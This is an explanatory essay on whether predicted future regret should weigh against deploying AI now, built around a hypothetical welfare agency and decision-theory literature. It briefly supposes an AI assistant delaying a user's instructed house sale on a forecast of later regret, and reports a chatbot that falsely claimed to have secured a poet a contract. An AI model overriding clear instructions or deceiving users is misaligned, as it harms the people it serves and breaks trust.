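# Should foreseeable future regret count against deploying AI now?

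## What is the problem of foreseeable regret in AI deployment?

Foreseeable regret is regret that someone can predict before making the choice that leads to it. In AI deployment, it becomes a problem when an organisation has good reason to hand a task to an AI system now, but expects people to judge the matter differently years later and could not easily take the task back. Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem in choices about careers, pensions and children.

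A hypothetical public agency that decides welfare claims can either keep its human caseworkers (Keep) or disband the staff and use an AI system instead (Replace). The public now values speed, low cost and consistent treatment, and by that standard we can give Replace an invented score of 10 and Keep a 6. In ten years, the public may care much more about a claimant's chance to be heard by another person. By that later standard, Replace scores 2 and Keep still scores 6.

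| Option | Score by the present standard | Score by the possible standard in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 2 |
| Keep | 6 | 6 |

In both columns, the AI system handles the same claims at the same speed and error rate. Yet Replace leads by four points today and may trail by four points in ten years. Should officials choosing today give the right-hand column any weight?

### Preference, regret and irreversibility

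A *preference* ranks one option above another, all things considered. The public today prefers Replace to Keep. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) uses notation from decision theory, in which someone prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B), where U(A), the utility of A, is a number for how much the person wants A. *Preference Change* also treats strict preference as meaning that nobody can prefer A to B and B to A at once. The table's two columns therefore cannot belong to a single ranking. Each column reflects a *standard of evaluation* at a particular date, which is the set of values and preferences by which a person or group judges outcomes at that time.

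*Regret* is a later all-things-considered preference that one had chosen otherwise. This is close to what Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, calls "all-in regret", in which a person would change the decision if they still could. Other philosophers include pain in the definition. For Howard, in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, regret combines painful, self-reproachful feelings about a bad choice with a wish to undo it and an intention to act differently next time. Pain matters in a person's life, but a public can want its caseworkers back without anyone feeling pain, so in the agency's case it makes sense to separate the preference from the feeling.

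Howard also distinguishes regret from disappointment and remorse. Disappointment compares what happened with what one hoped for, while regret compares it with what would have happened under another choice. If the AI system saves less money than the agency forecast but still does better than the caseworkers would have done, the officials have grounds for disappointment but not regret. Remorse concerns a moral wrong and can be fitting even when everything turns out well, as in Howard's example of a parent who bets a child's college fund at a casino and wins.

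*Predicted regret* is a present belief that regret will follow. Howard points out that such a belief differs from dread, since it need not involve any painful feeling now, nor any agreement now with the later verdict. An official can be fairly sure that the public will want the caseworkers back and also think that the public will be wrong. (Machine learning has a technical use of the word: there "regret" means the measured shortfall between what an algorithm achieved and what the best policy would have achieved.)

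The agency's choice would matter much less if the agency could reverse it in an afternoon. Replace is an *irreversible deployment*, one that people cannot undo later, or can undo only at a cost that makes undoing it unlikely. No law of nature prevents the agency from hiring caseworkers again. But the old staff will have found other work, the people who trained new recruits will have gone with them, and so will much unwritten knowledge of how to handle a difficult claim. Howard notes the same feature in medicine, where patients often find out what a treatment is worth to them only when they can no longer choose another. A public in that position can regret its choice and do little about it. (Lock-in, where values or institutions persist because people have lost the means of changing them, is a wider condition.)

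### Three reasons for a later change of mind

The public might turn against Replace because it learned something, because its values changed, or because the original choice reflected a passing temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, 2022) makes much the same distinctions, separating preference changes that result from changes in belief, changes in basic evaluations, and the effects of time. An official trying to look ahead needs to treat the three differently, and ordinary decision theory handles only one of them well.

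Ordinary decision theory here means expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing good means to one's ends. A decider gives each possible outcome of an option a utility, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

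EU(option) = sum of P(outcome) × U(outcome)

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the calculation with a university application. A student has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance. Applying and getting in is worth 20, applying and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The expected value of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is greater than 0, so the student should apply.

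This framework easily handles changes of mind caused by new facts. Suppose that the agency's score of 10 for Replace is an expected utility. The officials see a 0.8 chance that the system will decide claims reliably, worth 14, and a 0.2 chance that it will wrongly refuse many people, worth −6, so Replace comes to 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × (−6) = 10. After the launch, an audit finds a series of wrongful refusals, and the public lowers its probability that the system is reliable to 0.3. Replace now comes to 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × (−6) = 0, below the 6 for Keep, so the public now prefers Keep even though its values haven't changed. Any probability below 0.6 would have reversed the ranking.

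In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, someone offers you a lottery ticket in each hand. You are indifferent until you learn that the left one is the winner. You wanted a winning ticket all along, and the only preference that changed is one you had derived from that want and your beliefs.

Suppose instead that the audit finds the system as reliable as the agency promised, but people still come to rank Keep above Replace because they now care about a human hearing in a way they did not before. This is *preference change* in the strict sense, a change in what someone wants or values that new facts alone do not explain. The probabilities are the same, but U has changed, and the formula has room for only one U. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that once evaluations shift over time, it is unclear whether a decider should use only the utilities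 they hold when choosing or also those of their past and future selves. The officials must decide whether to enter 10, 2, or a number in between before they can begin the calculation.

Learning something is harder to distinguish from changing what one wants in real life than in theory. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and stops caring for company. The information in the letter causes the new preference but doesn't justify it in the way the winning number justified choosing the left ticket. If a claimant died after a wrongful refusal, the public might learn from the news that the system is less reliable than they had thought. The news might also change what they think a claimant is owed.

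Some economists would deny that values change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in a well-known 1977 paper that stable tastes can explain even addiction and fashion. On this view, people who wore shoulder pads wanted social distinction all along, and stopped wearing them when they no longer provided it. The same explanation could apply to the agency. Perhaps the public has always wanted respectful treatment, and will learn from ten years of automated letters that an AI system does not provide it.

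Sometimes that account will be right, and officials can then treat the case as one of new facts and use the formula unchanged. But it has drawbacks as a general policy. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model with fixed tastes often needs assumptions as ad hoc as the changes of taste it was meant to remove, and that drugs, illness and growing up plainly act on the brain, where a person's preferences reside. The redescription also implies that today's public already holds the preference in question, which officials can check, at least roughly, by asking people now. If people say they do not much mind who decides a claim so long as the decision is quick and correct, the hidden, permanent taste begins to look like something assumed only to keep tastes fixed in the model.

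Temptation reverses a preference only temporarily. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a series over a coffee break but, after watching it, prefers to watch another. An agency can behave similarly. Its officials might prefer Keep all year, then give the immediate saving so much weight in the last weeks before the budget closes that they sign the contract for Replace, and by spring want the caseworkers back. A reversal that happens only because an option draws closer in time is an instance of *time inconsistency*. It is a problem for the formula too, since the officials learned nothing between autumn and spring and yet ranked the options differently. But their later disapproval is a return to a view they held before, whereas the public that comes to value a human hearing has formed a new view.

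### Bad luck and changed values

Each of these changes of mind can end in regret, and the regret may feel the same in each case. *When Should we Regret?* (McQueen, 2017) uses a set of characters to show the differences. Sam loves trying unfamiliar food, orders an exotic dish, and gets sick. She judges the bad outcome by the values she had when she ordered. David knows that alcohol disagrees with him, but he orders a strong cocktail on a first date against his better judgement and makes a fool of himself. Kim, a 48-year-old investment banker, enjoyed finance at 25 and got roughly the career she wanted, but what she wants has changed, and she now wishes she had spent her life as an environmental activist.

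The contrast between Sam and Kim matters most for the agency. The expected utility sum already includes a regret like Sam's, because the term 0.2 × (−6) represents the possible future in which the system fails and people wish they had kept the caseworkers. An official who subtracted more points because the public would regret that failure would count the same misfortune twice, except for any extra pain the regret itself causes.

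Howard and McQueen disagree about whether regret over bad luck is fitting. Howard imagines selling a butcher a five-dollar lottery ticket for twenty dollars and then seeing it win. The sale was sensible, but Howard thinks the seller may properly regret it. McQueen holds that people should resist regret over any decision that was justified when they made it. The agency doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the bad outcome counts in its calculation either way.

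A regret like Kim's has no such place. When the officials calculate the score of 10 by present values, they leave out the possibility that a later public may give the same result a 2, unless today's public cares what its successors will think. For the later verdict to count, someone has to include it deliberately and defend how much weight it gets.

McQueen would leave it out in Kim's case, partly because Kim at 18 had no grounds for expecting to become the person she is at 48. That reason is weaker for the agency, whose officials have some grounds for expecting the public's standard to change. How good such grounds can be is open to question, especially when a choice brings a transformative experience, which changes a person's core values in addition to being impossible to know beforehand.

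### Who decides, and whose disapproval counts

Most of the philosophical writing is about people choosing for themselves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks whether such a person should go by current values, past ones, future ones or some mixture. In one of the book's cases, which Burri discusses, Fernando can join a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, and he can never withdraw. He would like to join, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Only Fernando will disapprove and only he has to live on the pension, so his question is how far he may bind his future self. In a 2021 post of the same title on Open for Debate, a Cardiff University blog, Pettigrew compares a person to a collective of selves, in which the present self holds power for a time and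 owes the later ones some regard.

An institution choosing for others cannot rely on that picture for long. The officials who sign the contract may never file a claim, so the disapproval that matters will mostly come from other people, some of whom are not yet part of the public. A child who is eight today may be a claimant in ten years, and some of today's voters will have died by then. The public's standard can therefore move from the left-hand column to the right-hand one without anyone changing their mind.

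Even at a single date, the public includes groups that may score the same system very differently, such as taxpayers and claimants. An average of 10 can include a 3 among the people who depend on the system. So the agency, unlike Fernando, has to decide whether it answers to those who give it its mandate now, to those who will live with the result, or to both in some proportion.

Institutions can also help to produce the values by which people later judge them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a government that nudges a contentedly childless citizen into adopting. The citizen comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. Pettigrew argues that this gladness alone cannot settle whether the nudge was legitimate, because the nudge changed the citizen's values, and the values held beforehand must count too. (With the figures he picks for the example, the nudge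 is legitimate even when they are counted.) If later gratitude alone cannot justify what an institution did, this raises the question of how much later disapproval should count against it.

An AI system acting for a user is in a different position from both. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to sell the family house, and the assistant's model of the user, built from years of messages and purchases, gives a high probability that the user will want the house back within five years. As in Fernando's case, the later disapproval is the user's own. But Fernando weighs his future self's wishes on his own authority, while the assistant has only the authority that its user and developer have given it. If the assistant delays the sale because of the forecast, it overrides a clear instruction for the sake of a future self who may never exist. If it goes ahead, it helps the user do something it had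 reason to expect they would regret. Any rule the developer builds in will also apply to every user, including the many for whom the forecast is wrong.

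## Can people know in advance how they will judge a choice?

When officials enter a 2 in the right-hand column of the agency's table, they are predicting a judgment by a standard that the public does not yet hold. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that for some of the biggest choices in life, people cannot know beforehand how good or bad the outcome will be for them. If her argument also applies to public agencies, the officials have no sound way to predict later disapproval, which is a problem even before they decide how much weight to give it.

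### Paul's argument from transformative experience

Paul's *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have a one-time chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would change you permanently. You would gain immortal strength and new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood (from farm animals, so no human gets hurt). All your friends have accepted the offer and tell you they love being vampires, but say a human can't understand what it is like.

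You cannot decide whether to become a vampire the way most people would try to, by imagining each life and asking which you would rather have, because you cannot imagine being a vampire. The enthusiasm of friends who have become vampires doesn't help you decide either, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

The example combines two kinds of change. An *epistemic transformation* teaches someone what an experience is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Paul illustrates this with a choice at breakfast in Thailand between ripe pineapple, which you like, and ripe durian, which you have never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits and others find it repulsive. You can't choose by comparing the tastes, because you know only one of them. The stakes are low, so you can flip a coin. A *personal transformation* changes someone's core preferences, and a transformative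 experience in the full sense does both. Her realistic examples are a person deaf from birth, whose life is built around the Deaf community, deciding whether to get a cochlear implant, and anyone deciding whether to have a first child.

Villiger's overview of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), explains how the argument challenges expected utility theory, which needs a value for every possible outcome. Part of that value is *subjective value*, which includes what it is like to live through the outcome. According to Paul, people assess subjective value by simulating the outcome in their minds, and they can do this only for kinds of experience they have already had. On this account, someone who has never been a parent cannot supply the value that the theory needs for becoming one.

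Suppose, with invented figures, that staying childless is worth 6 to you, and that having a child brings a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth *x* and a 0.1 chance of a much harder one worth *y*. You need to know whether 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* is more than 6. Better medical statistics would make the probabilities more accurate, but they wouldn't give you *x* or *y*. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people who stay childless because of what they think parenthood would be like for them are choosing no more rationally than people who become parents on the same basis. Personal transformation adds another problem, because becoming a parent may change how much you value sleep, friends and work.

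Paul accepts that people can learn from testimony and science, and that they could decide based on impersonal facts about how others respond to an experience, but she thinks this would be an unsatisfying way to make a deeply personal choice. As Villiger points out, her argument also requires utilities to be real mental states that people consult when they deliberate. Many economists instead treat a utility function as a summary of someone's choices, and on their view a prospective parent whose choices are consistent isn't missing any utilities.

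Paul proposes that you ask instead whether you want to discover who you will become, whether or not you end up liking it. Few philosophers have accepted this, and Villiger reports three objections. First, if an unknown subjective value might outweigh everything known about an option, as Paul holds, it might also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what sort of value discovery has. If it lies in how the discovery feels, nobody can know it beforehand, and if it lies elsewhere, then by Paul's reasoning it isn't enough to settle the choice. Third, the proposal doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as becoming a parent and entering a monastery.

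The proposal looks even worse for the welfare agency. A person may reasonably take a risk with their own life out of curiosity about who they will become, but officials who disbanded the caseworkers to find out what the public would become would be taking that risk with other people's claims.

### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a related difficulty three decades earlier in *Opting*, a paper from the mid-1980s. There, and again in *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. An example of a small decision is choosing from a shelf of identical boxes of corn flakes (Oxford University Press, 2021). The shopper has no reason to prefer one box, so simply picks. Decision theory suits medium decisions, where people compare options by their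 merits.

Her big decisions are different. *Opting* lists four features of the central kind, which she calls opting. The choice is likely to transform the person's beliefs and utilities. It is irrevocable or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person knows both things when choosing. And the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence", because the person goes on measuring the life they chose against it. Her tentative examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne and a gifted young person choosing between the concert piano and mathematics.

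*Converting* also transforms a life, but converts typically feel that there is no other way, and they look back on their old lives as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy, who went to live among the peasants, was closer to a convert than to an opter. In *drifting*, people take small steps without recognising that the steps together amount to a transforming and hard-to-reverse commitment.

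A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* describes what may be her most useful case. A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. His forecast was correct, so ignorance of the kind Paul describes wasn't his main trouble. He disapproved of the change beforehand and approved of it afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether he chose rightly, and asks on whose behalf anyone could answer. Even with a perfect forecast of the agency's right-hand column, the officials would be in a similar position.

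Ullmann-Margalit excluded decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a judge's sentence, but drifting is a familiar way for institutions to change too. The agency might give the AI system the simplest claims as a trial, leave a few vacancies unfilled because the trial went well, and then give it the harder claims because too few caseworkers remain to handle them. The agency would then have adopted Replace without ever deciding to. How well people can forecast their later judgment hardly matters in that case, because nobody saw a decision that called for a forecast.

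### Can other people's experience fill the gap?

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, rejects Paul's argument and denies that parenthood is unimaginable before it happens. Harman sometimes had parental feelings for her sister, who is seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby whom Harman also loved. When she had her own child, it felt much as she had expected. She grants that nobody knows which version of parenthood they will get, such as whether the pregnancy will be easy or the baby will sleep. But people can know a good deal about what each version would be like. For instance, someone who has been through depression has a fair idea of what postpartum depression would involve.

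Paul replies that if Harman's earlier experiences were similar enough, becoming a parent was not transformative for *her* (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*). This protects Paul's argument but makes it harder to apply, because whether a choice is transformative then depends on who is making it. A public that has spent years dealing with automated banks and call centres may already know much of what an automated welfare office would be like.

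In her other objection, Harman argues that people can know the value of an experience even if they can't imagine it. She describes a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated and is glad to have opened it, and their lives seem more fulfilling afterwards. You can rationally open the box with no idea what is inside. You could also rationally leave it shut if everyone who had opened it seemed lastingly less happy.

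This seems right about the boxes, but people rarely agree as much about anything important. Reports about parenthood are mixed, and Harman allows that parents may leave out the hard parts or let love for their own child bias their view of whether their lives went better. She answers that a decision is rational if it makes sense on the evidence the decider has, even when that evidence is poor. This is a good defence of the decider, but it is less reassuring to claimants, who need the agency's evidence to be good.

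Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015), shows how to handle mixed reports. If you don't know how much you would value an outcome, you can treat that as one more uncertain fact about the world. Ordinary decision theory lists possible states of the world, S. Pettigrew splits each of them according to which of several possible utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on, is yours. The expected utility of an act A becomes

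EU(A) = sum of P(S and uᵢ, if A) × uᵢ(A and S)

where the sum runs over every combination of state and utility function. You don't need to imagine the experience to write down the possible values, since those are just numbers, and you can gather evidence about which is yours as you would about anything else.

In Pettigrew's example, a survey of a population you belong to finds that 70 per cent assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 per cent a low one. Without other evidence, you might be 70 per cent confident that you would assign a high one. Suppose the high utility is 10, the low one is 0 and the utility of staying childless is 6 (these three figures are invented). The expected utility of having a child is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than that of staying childless. If you then learn that the people surveyed differ from you in almost everything else they value, you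 should no longer trust the 70 per cent. If your confidence falls below 60 per cent, staying childless has the higher expected utility.

Paul objects that a person who decides this way is not choosing authentically, because the values in the calculation came from strangers. Pettigrew answers that using other people's reports to learn about yourself is different from following the majority. The survey example supports him, because someone who was merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to drop the 70 per cent figure on learning that the majority was unlike them.

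A harder problem is deciding which group's figures to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural does not know that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience, because she may turn out to be one of those who decline it. With a transformative experience, she may not even know which of her traits matter. She can still do Pettigrew's sum, which needs only degrees of belief, but she should expect the result to change a lot as she learns more.

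Harman and Pettigrew seem to have the better case that people can form a reasonable probability about their later judgement. That leaves Paul mainly with a claim about what it takes for a person's choice about their own life to be their own.

### When the decider is an institution

That remaining claim has much less force for a public agency, because we more or less expect a civil service to use the impersonal method that Paul finds unsatisfying for a person. Officials choosing between Keep and Replace need to know how many people will come to want a human hearing, and how strongly. They are not trying to be true to themselves, and they would be doing their jobs badly if they decided by imagining how they personally would feel about an automated refusal.

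Institutions also have access to more cases than individuals do. Ullmann-Margalit observes that marrying is rare in one person's life but common across a population, so the same decisions look different from an institutional perspective. A pension ministry can study millions of retirements, while each worker retires only once or twice.

With such data the officials could apply Pettigrew's method directly. Say they think there is a 0.7 chance that the public in ten years will give Replace a 2, and a 0.3 chance that it will still give it a 10. The expected later score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, below the 6 for Keep. (How far 4.4 should count against today's 10 is another matter, which Pettigrew treats as a question of how to weight earlier and later selves.)

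The 0.7 is hard to justify. Parenthood has countless precedents, but one of the first agencies to replace its whole staff would have few, and perhaps none that had run for ten years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones. If their claimants already disliked the old service, their experience could mislead an agency whose claimants trust its caseworkers. This is Moss's difficulty about groups, applied to agencies instead of mothers.

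Officials need to ask people who have explained a family crisis to an automated system and been refused, though they don't need to have gone through it themselves. A trial that records only speed and error rates would leave out what that experience is like.

People may come to judge a choice by standards that no one has yet thought of. Villiger mentions a proposal by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson that transformative experience is an instance of a wider problem, *awareness growth*, in which a decider comes to recognise possibilities they had never considered. The officials have considered that the public may come to care more about being heard, but in ten years people may instead care about something that no survey now covers. Pettigrew's method assigns probabilities to the utility functions the decider has listed, and an official who has left out the right one may not notice.

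### How well people forecast regret and change

*Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) reports four studies comparing the regret people anticipated with the regret people felt. In one, students overestimated how much more they would regret nearly winning a contest than clearly losing it. In the other three, subway riders overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after narrowly missing a train than after missing it by a wide margin. The researchers attributed this to people being better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. They concluded that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying protection they don't need.

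These studies measured people's feelings about low-stakes events. A commuter who shrugs off a missed train would still rather have caught it, and that preference is the kind of regret that matters for the agency. The results are a reason to distrust an official who says the public will be distraught, but they give little reason to doubt that the public will want the caseworkers back.

Researchers also disagree about how large such errors are. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the wording of the questions accounts for part of the broader finding that people overestimate how strongly events will affect them. People asked for a prediction tend to describe how they will feel about the event, but when later asked how they feel in general, they may hardly be thinking about it. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the overestimate also appears in studies without this flaw.

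Research on changing values points to an error in the other direction, with people underestimating how much they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) describes studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, who either reported how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years or predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The paper compares the predictions of people at one age with the reports of people a decade older. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in future. This error could also lead people to overpay for future experiences. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform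 that week.

The comparison relies on memory, so if people exaggerate how much they have changed, the predictions might be accurate and the reports wrong. For personality, the researchers checked their results against a survey that had measured the same adults about a decade apart, and the predictions still fell short of the measured change. For values, which matter more here, the comparison rests on what people remembered. In a later study close to the agency's situation, Van Ryzin (2016) found the same pattern in the work motivations of public service professionals.

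Neither line of research asked people to make a transformative choice. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) that comes closer. It found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That counts against Paul's claim that mental simulation fails in a special way when the experience is new. But people could be mediocre at predicting both. The finding also concerns how people will feel, which may differ from how they will judge the choice.

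The two errors can occur together if the agency surveys today's public about whether they would regret losing the caseworkers. People may exaggerate how upset they would be if their values changed, and also underestimate how much their values will change. These errors will not neatly cancel out, because one concerns the strength of a feeling and the other the chance that a standard changes. An official who takes the end of history illusion seriously should expect values to change more than people predict, but that change could just as well make the public fonder of the AI system.

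### Can AI supply a better forecast?

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI advice cannot close the gap in people's knowledge of how they will later judge a transformative choice. The paper assumes an ideal system that draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, so the argument does not depend on the faults of present models.

Villiger argues that the data needed for such predictions do not exist. A system can learn to predict whether a convict will reoffend because past records show who did. To predict how much you would value parenthood, it would need records of how much parents value it on a scale that you share, but utility has no common scale. Utility is somewhat like temperature, where you can't interpret a reading of 20 without knowing whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and you need two fixed points to convert between them. Villiger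 thinks no such points link one person's utilities to another's. Researchers can instead ask people to rate an outcome from 1 to 7, but people may mean different things by the same rating, the steps between ratings may not be equal, and how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value.

A system could predict what people will choose, as a film service does from a viewer's history, without estimating how much they value each option. This works when people choose what they prefer. If Paul is right, people facing a transformative choice don't know which option is better for them, so their choices are weak evidence of each option's value.

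Villiger concludes that even with more personal data, AI can offer only other people's values about the outcome in question or your own values about something else. Villiger discusses a proposal by Earp and colleagues (2024) for a *personalised patient preference predictor*, which would use a patient's emails, blog posts and social media to estimate which treatment they would want if they could no longer say so. Applied to parenthood, such a system might count how many baby videos you watch. But the count can't predict anything without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos come to value parenthood more, and this comes from other people. The system could instead use a generalisation drawn only from your own past, for instance that you tend to enjoy the options you write about most warmly. The prediction would then rest on your values, but not on your values about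 parenthood, which you have yet to form.

Villiger adds that even perfect predictions would not settle how much weight future preferences deserve, because that is a normative question. This part of the argument seems correct, and the example of the boring but happy father illustrates the same point without involving any technology.

The rest of the argument is less secure. The dilemma is a problem only if a rational choice has to rest on values the chooser already has about the new experience, and Pettigrew disputes that premise. On his view, other people's values are evidence about yours, and a system that sorted this evidence well would be useful even without certainty. Villiger asks why favorable writing about an option should predict its value if that value is inaccessible. Researchers could test whether it does by recording the system's predictions before people choose and comparing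 them with what the same people say years later. The conclusion is also in slight tension with Villiger's earlier work. The 2024 overview describes Villiger's own account, on which reflecting on one's desires and consulting testimony can make a transformative choice both rational and authentic. If so, AI that helped people do this would presumably be somewhat useful.

Some researchers have let people talk to simulated versions of their future selves. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* describes an experiment that divided almost 200 people facing a tough decision into four groups. Someone choosing a career might chat with one avatar who had become a doctor, with that avatar and a second who had become an engineer, or with those two and a bioengineering professor, a path the AI had suggested. A control group imagined their future selves unaided. Of those who met three avatars,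 20 per cent said they would choose the AI's suggestion.

The experiment shows that AI can add an option people will take seriously, but not whether they would be glad of it later. The researchers used only positive futures to avoid causing distress, so no avatar could warn anyone of regret. A UCLA Anderson Review research brief on such digital twins reports that participants rated the twins an average of 5.58 out of 7 for helping them see whether a path offered meaning and fitted their values. People could give a high rating straight after the conversation even if the twin was inaccurate. The brief also warns that showing people a single future self can subtly steer them.

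Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes steering of this kind the central problem. Ji's worry is that AI systems present *radical* uncertainty, where the value of an outcome may itself change through living with it, as if it were ordinary uncertainty about facts. A career tool might tell a student that computer science offers a good chance of employment. The figure may be accurate, but it leaves open what it would mean to become the person who lives that life. A score or ranking makes the future look more settled than it is, so that people have the appearance of opting while they are really converting or drifting. (Ji describes conversion as coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit's converts feel compelled and need not have been forced by anyone.)

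Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. He eventually took more than five hundred printed pages of chat records to the company's office in Hangzhou. Most of the harm came from the chatbot's false statements. The student is a better example because the student can be misled even when every figure is right.

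The remedy most relevant to forecasting is what Ji calls *existential honesty*, the principle that a system should make clear what it cannot know and which values its recommendation assumes. Suppose a contractor gives the welfare agency a model's forecast that 71 per cent of the public will approve of Replace in ten years. That number might combine a well-supported estimate of how reliably the system will decide claims with an unsupported assumption that people will still care most about speed and cost. Under Ji's standard, the contractor would have to separate the two and say which was the assumption.

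Ji's case is conceptual, with no experiment showing that people treat an AI forecast as more settled than the same forecast from a consultant or a confident relative. One could test this by giving two groups of officials the same figure, telling only one group which values it assumes, and comparing how sure they are. A forecast might also make officials consider that values may change when they otherwise would not. An agency that commissions no forecast and scores Replace by today's standard for all ten years is still predicting that the public's values will stay the same.

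## Does a prediction of regret count against a choice?

Suppose the officials have a trustworthy forecast that gives a high probability that in ten years most of the public will wish the agency had kept its caseworkers. Philosophers have offered three accounts of why this might count against Replace. The first is that the regret will be painful, and that pain counts against the choice. The second is that the regret is evidence of a flaw in Replace that the officials already have reason to care about. The third is that the regret is a sign that people's values may change in ways nobody yet understands. All three could be true at once, but each implies a different use of the forecast.

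### The pain of regret

Howard reports that the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call the appeal to pain a *hedonic justification*. People have reason to avoid painful feelings and regret is painful, so they have some reason to avoid any choice that will lead to it. The regret doesn't have to be reasonable. Howard imagines someone deciding whether to stay in a secure job or quit to become a contestant on a reality show. If the options are otherwise close, the prospect of a lifelong, nagging regret about the missed chance can settle the choice, even if the person now thinks the regret would be silly.

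In the agency's case the options are not close, because Replace leads by four points on the present standard. It also matters who would feel the regret. McQueen distinguishes *agent regret*, where people reproach themselves for something they did, from *impersonal regret* about events they didn't cause. The officials who signed the contract could feel agent regret, while claimants who never had a say could feel only impersonal regret. An official who turned down a better service to avoid years of self-reproach would be putting their own peace of mind ahead of the claimants' interests.

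Howard takes a similar view of parents who are reluctant to vaccinate a child. Some studies suggest that these parents expect to feel worse if the vaccine harmed the child than if refusing it led to similar harm. Howard doubts that the wish to avoid that pain should count in the decision, even as a tie-breaker.

In *Anticipated Emotions and Emotional Valence*, Moller (2011) argues that the mere fact that we will feel regretful, guilty or proud gives us little or no reason to act. Howard draws on Moller to object to the hedonic account. If only the pain of regret mattered, people would have as much reason to remove the feeling with antidepressants or psychotherapy as to avoid the choice that causes it. Howard distinguishes preferring not to feel regret about a choice from preferring not to make a choice you will regret. If a free and harmless pill stopped regret from hurting, the agency could,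 on the hedonic account, replace the caseworkers with the pill and consider the problem solved. But claimants who had taken the pill would still rather have a caseworker.

People sometimes do something like taking the pill. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) describes experiments in which participants chose between two equally attractive gambles, one safer and one riskier. Participants always learned the result of the gamble they chose. When they knew they would also learn the safer gamble's result whatever they chose, most chose the safer one. When they knew they would learn the riskier gamble's result whatever they chose, more people chose the riskier one. In both cases, they could avoid finding out that the gamble they had turned down would have paid more. An agency could protect itself in the same way by closing its last office with human staff, so that nobody could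 compare the two services.

The pill objection shows that pain is not the main reason to worry about regret, but not that pain counts for nothing. No such pill exists, and Zeelenberg argues that acting on anticipated regret can be rational when people predict it accurately. In one study that Zeelenberg cites, prompting people to think about the regret they might feel after unsafe sex reduced risky behaviour over the next five months. But in another study, consumers who thought about regret became more likely to choose an expensive, well-known brand over a cheaper and possibly better one. Officials who dread blame might likewise choose the most famous contractor over the one with the best system.

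### Regret theory

Economists have built the pain of regret into the expected utility calculation. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published *regret theory* in 1982, and Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) developed the idea independently. Bell suggests that expected utility theory may seem to fail to describe how people choose because it measures outcomes only in money, while people will give up some money to avoid regret.

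In a choice between A and B, regret theory starts with the value of each outcome apart from any regret, which we can write as c(A, s) for option A in state of the world s. It then adjusts this value by comparing it with what the other option would have given in the same state:

value of A in state s = c(A, s) + R(c(A, s) − c(B, s))

The function R is negative when B would have turned out better (regret), zero when the two are equal, and zero or positive when B would have turned out worse (Loomes and Sugden call this "rejoicing"). The adjusted values then go into the ordinary expected utility sum.

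The agency's earlier figures illustrate this, with the probability of a reliable system lowered to 0.62, just above the point at which the ranking changes. The example leaves out rejoicing and assumes that regret subtracts a tenth of the square of the shortfall from the value of the outcome. If the agency picks Replace and the system fails, the shortfall is 12 and regret subtracts 14.4. If it picks Keep when the system would have been reliable, the shortfall is 8 and regret subtracts 6.4.

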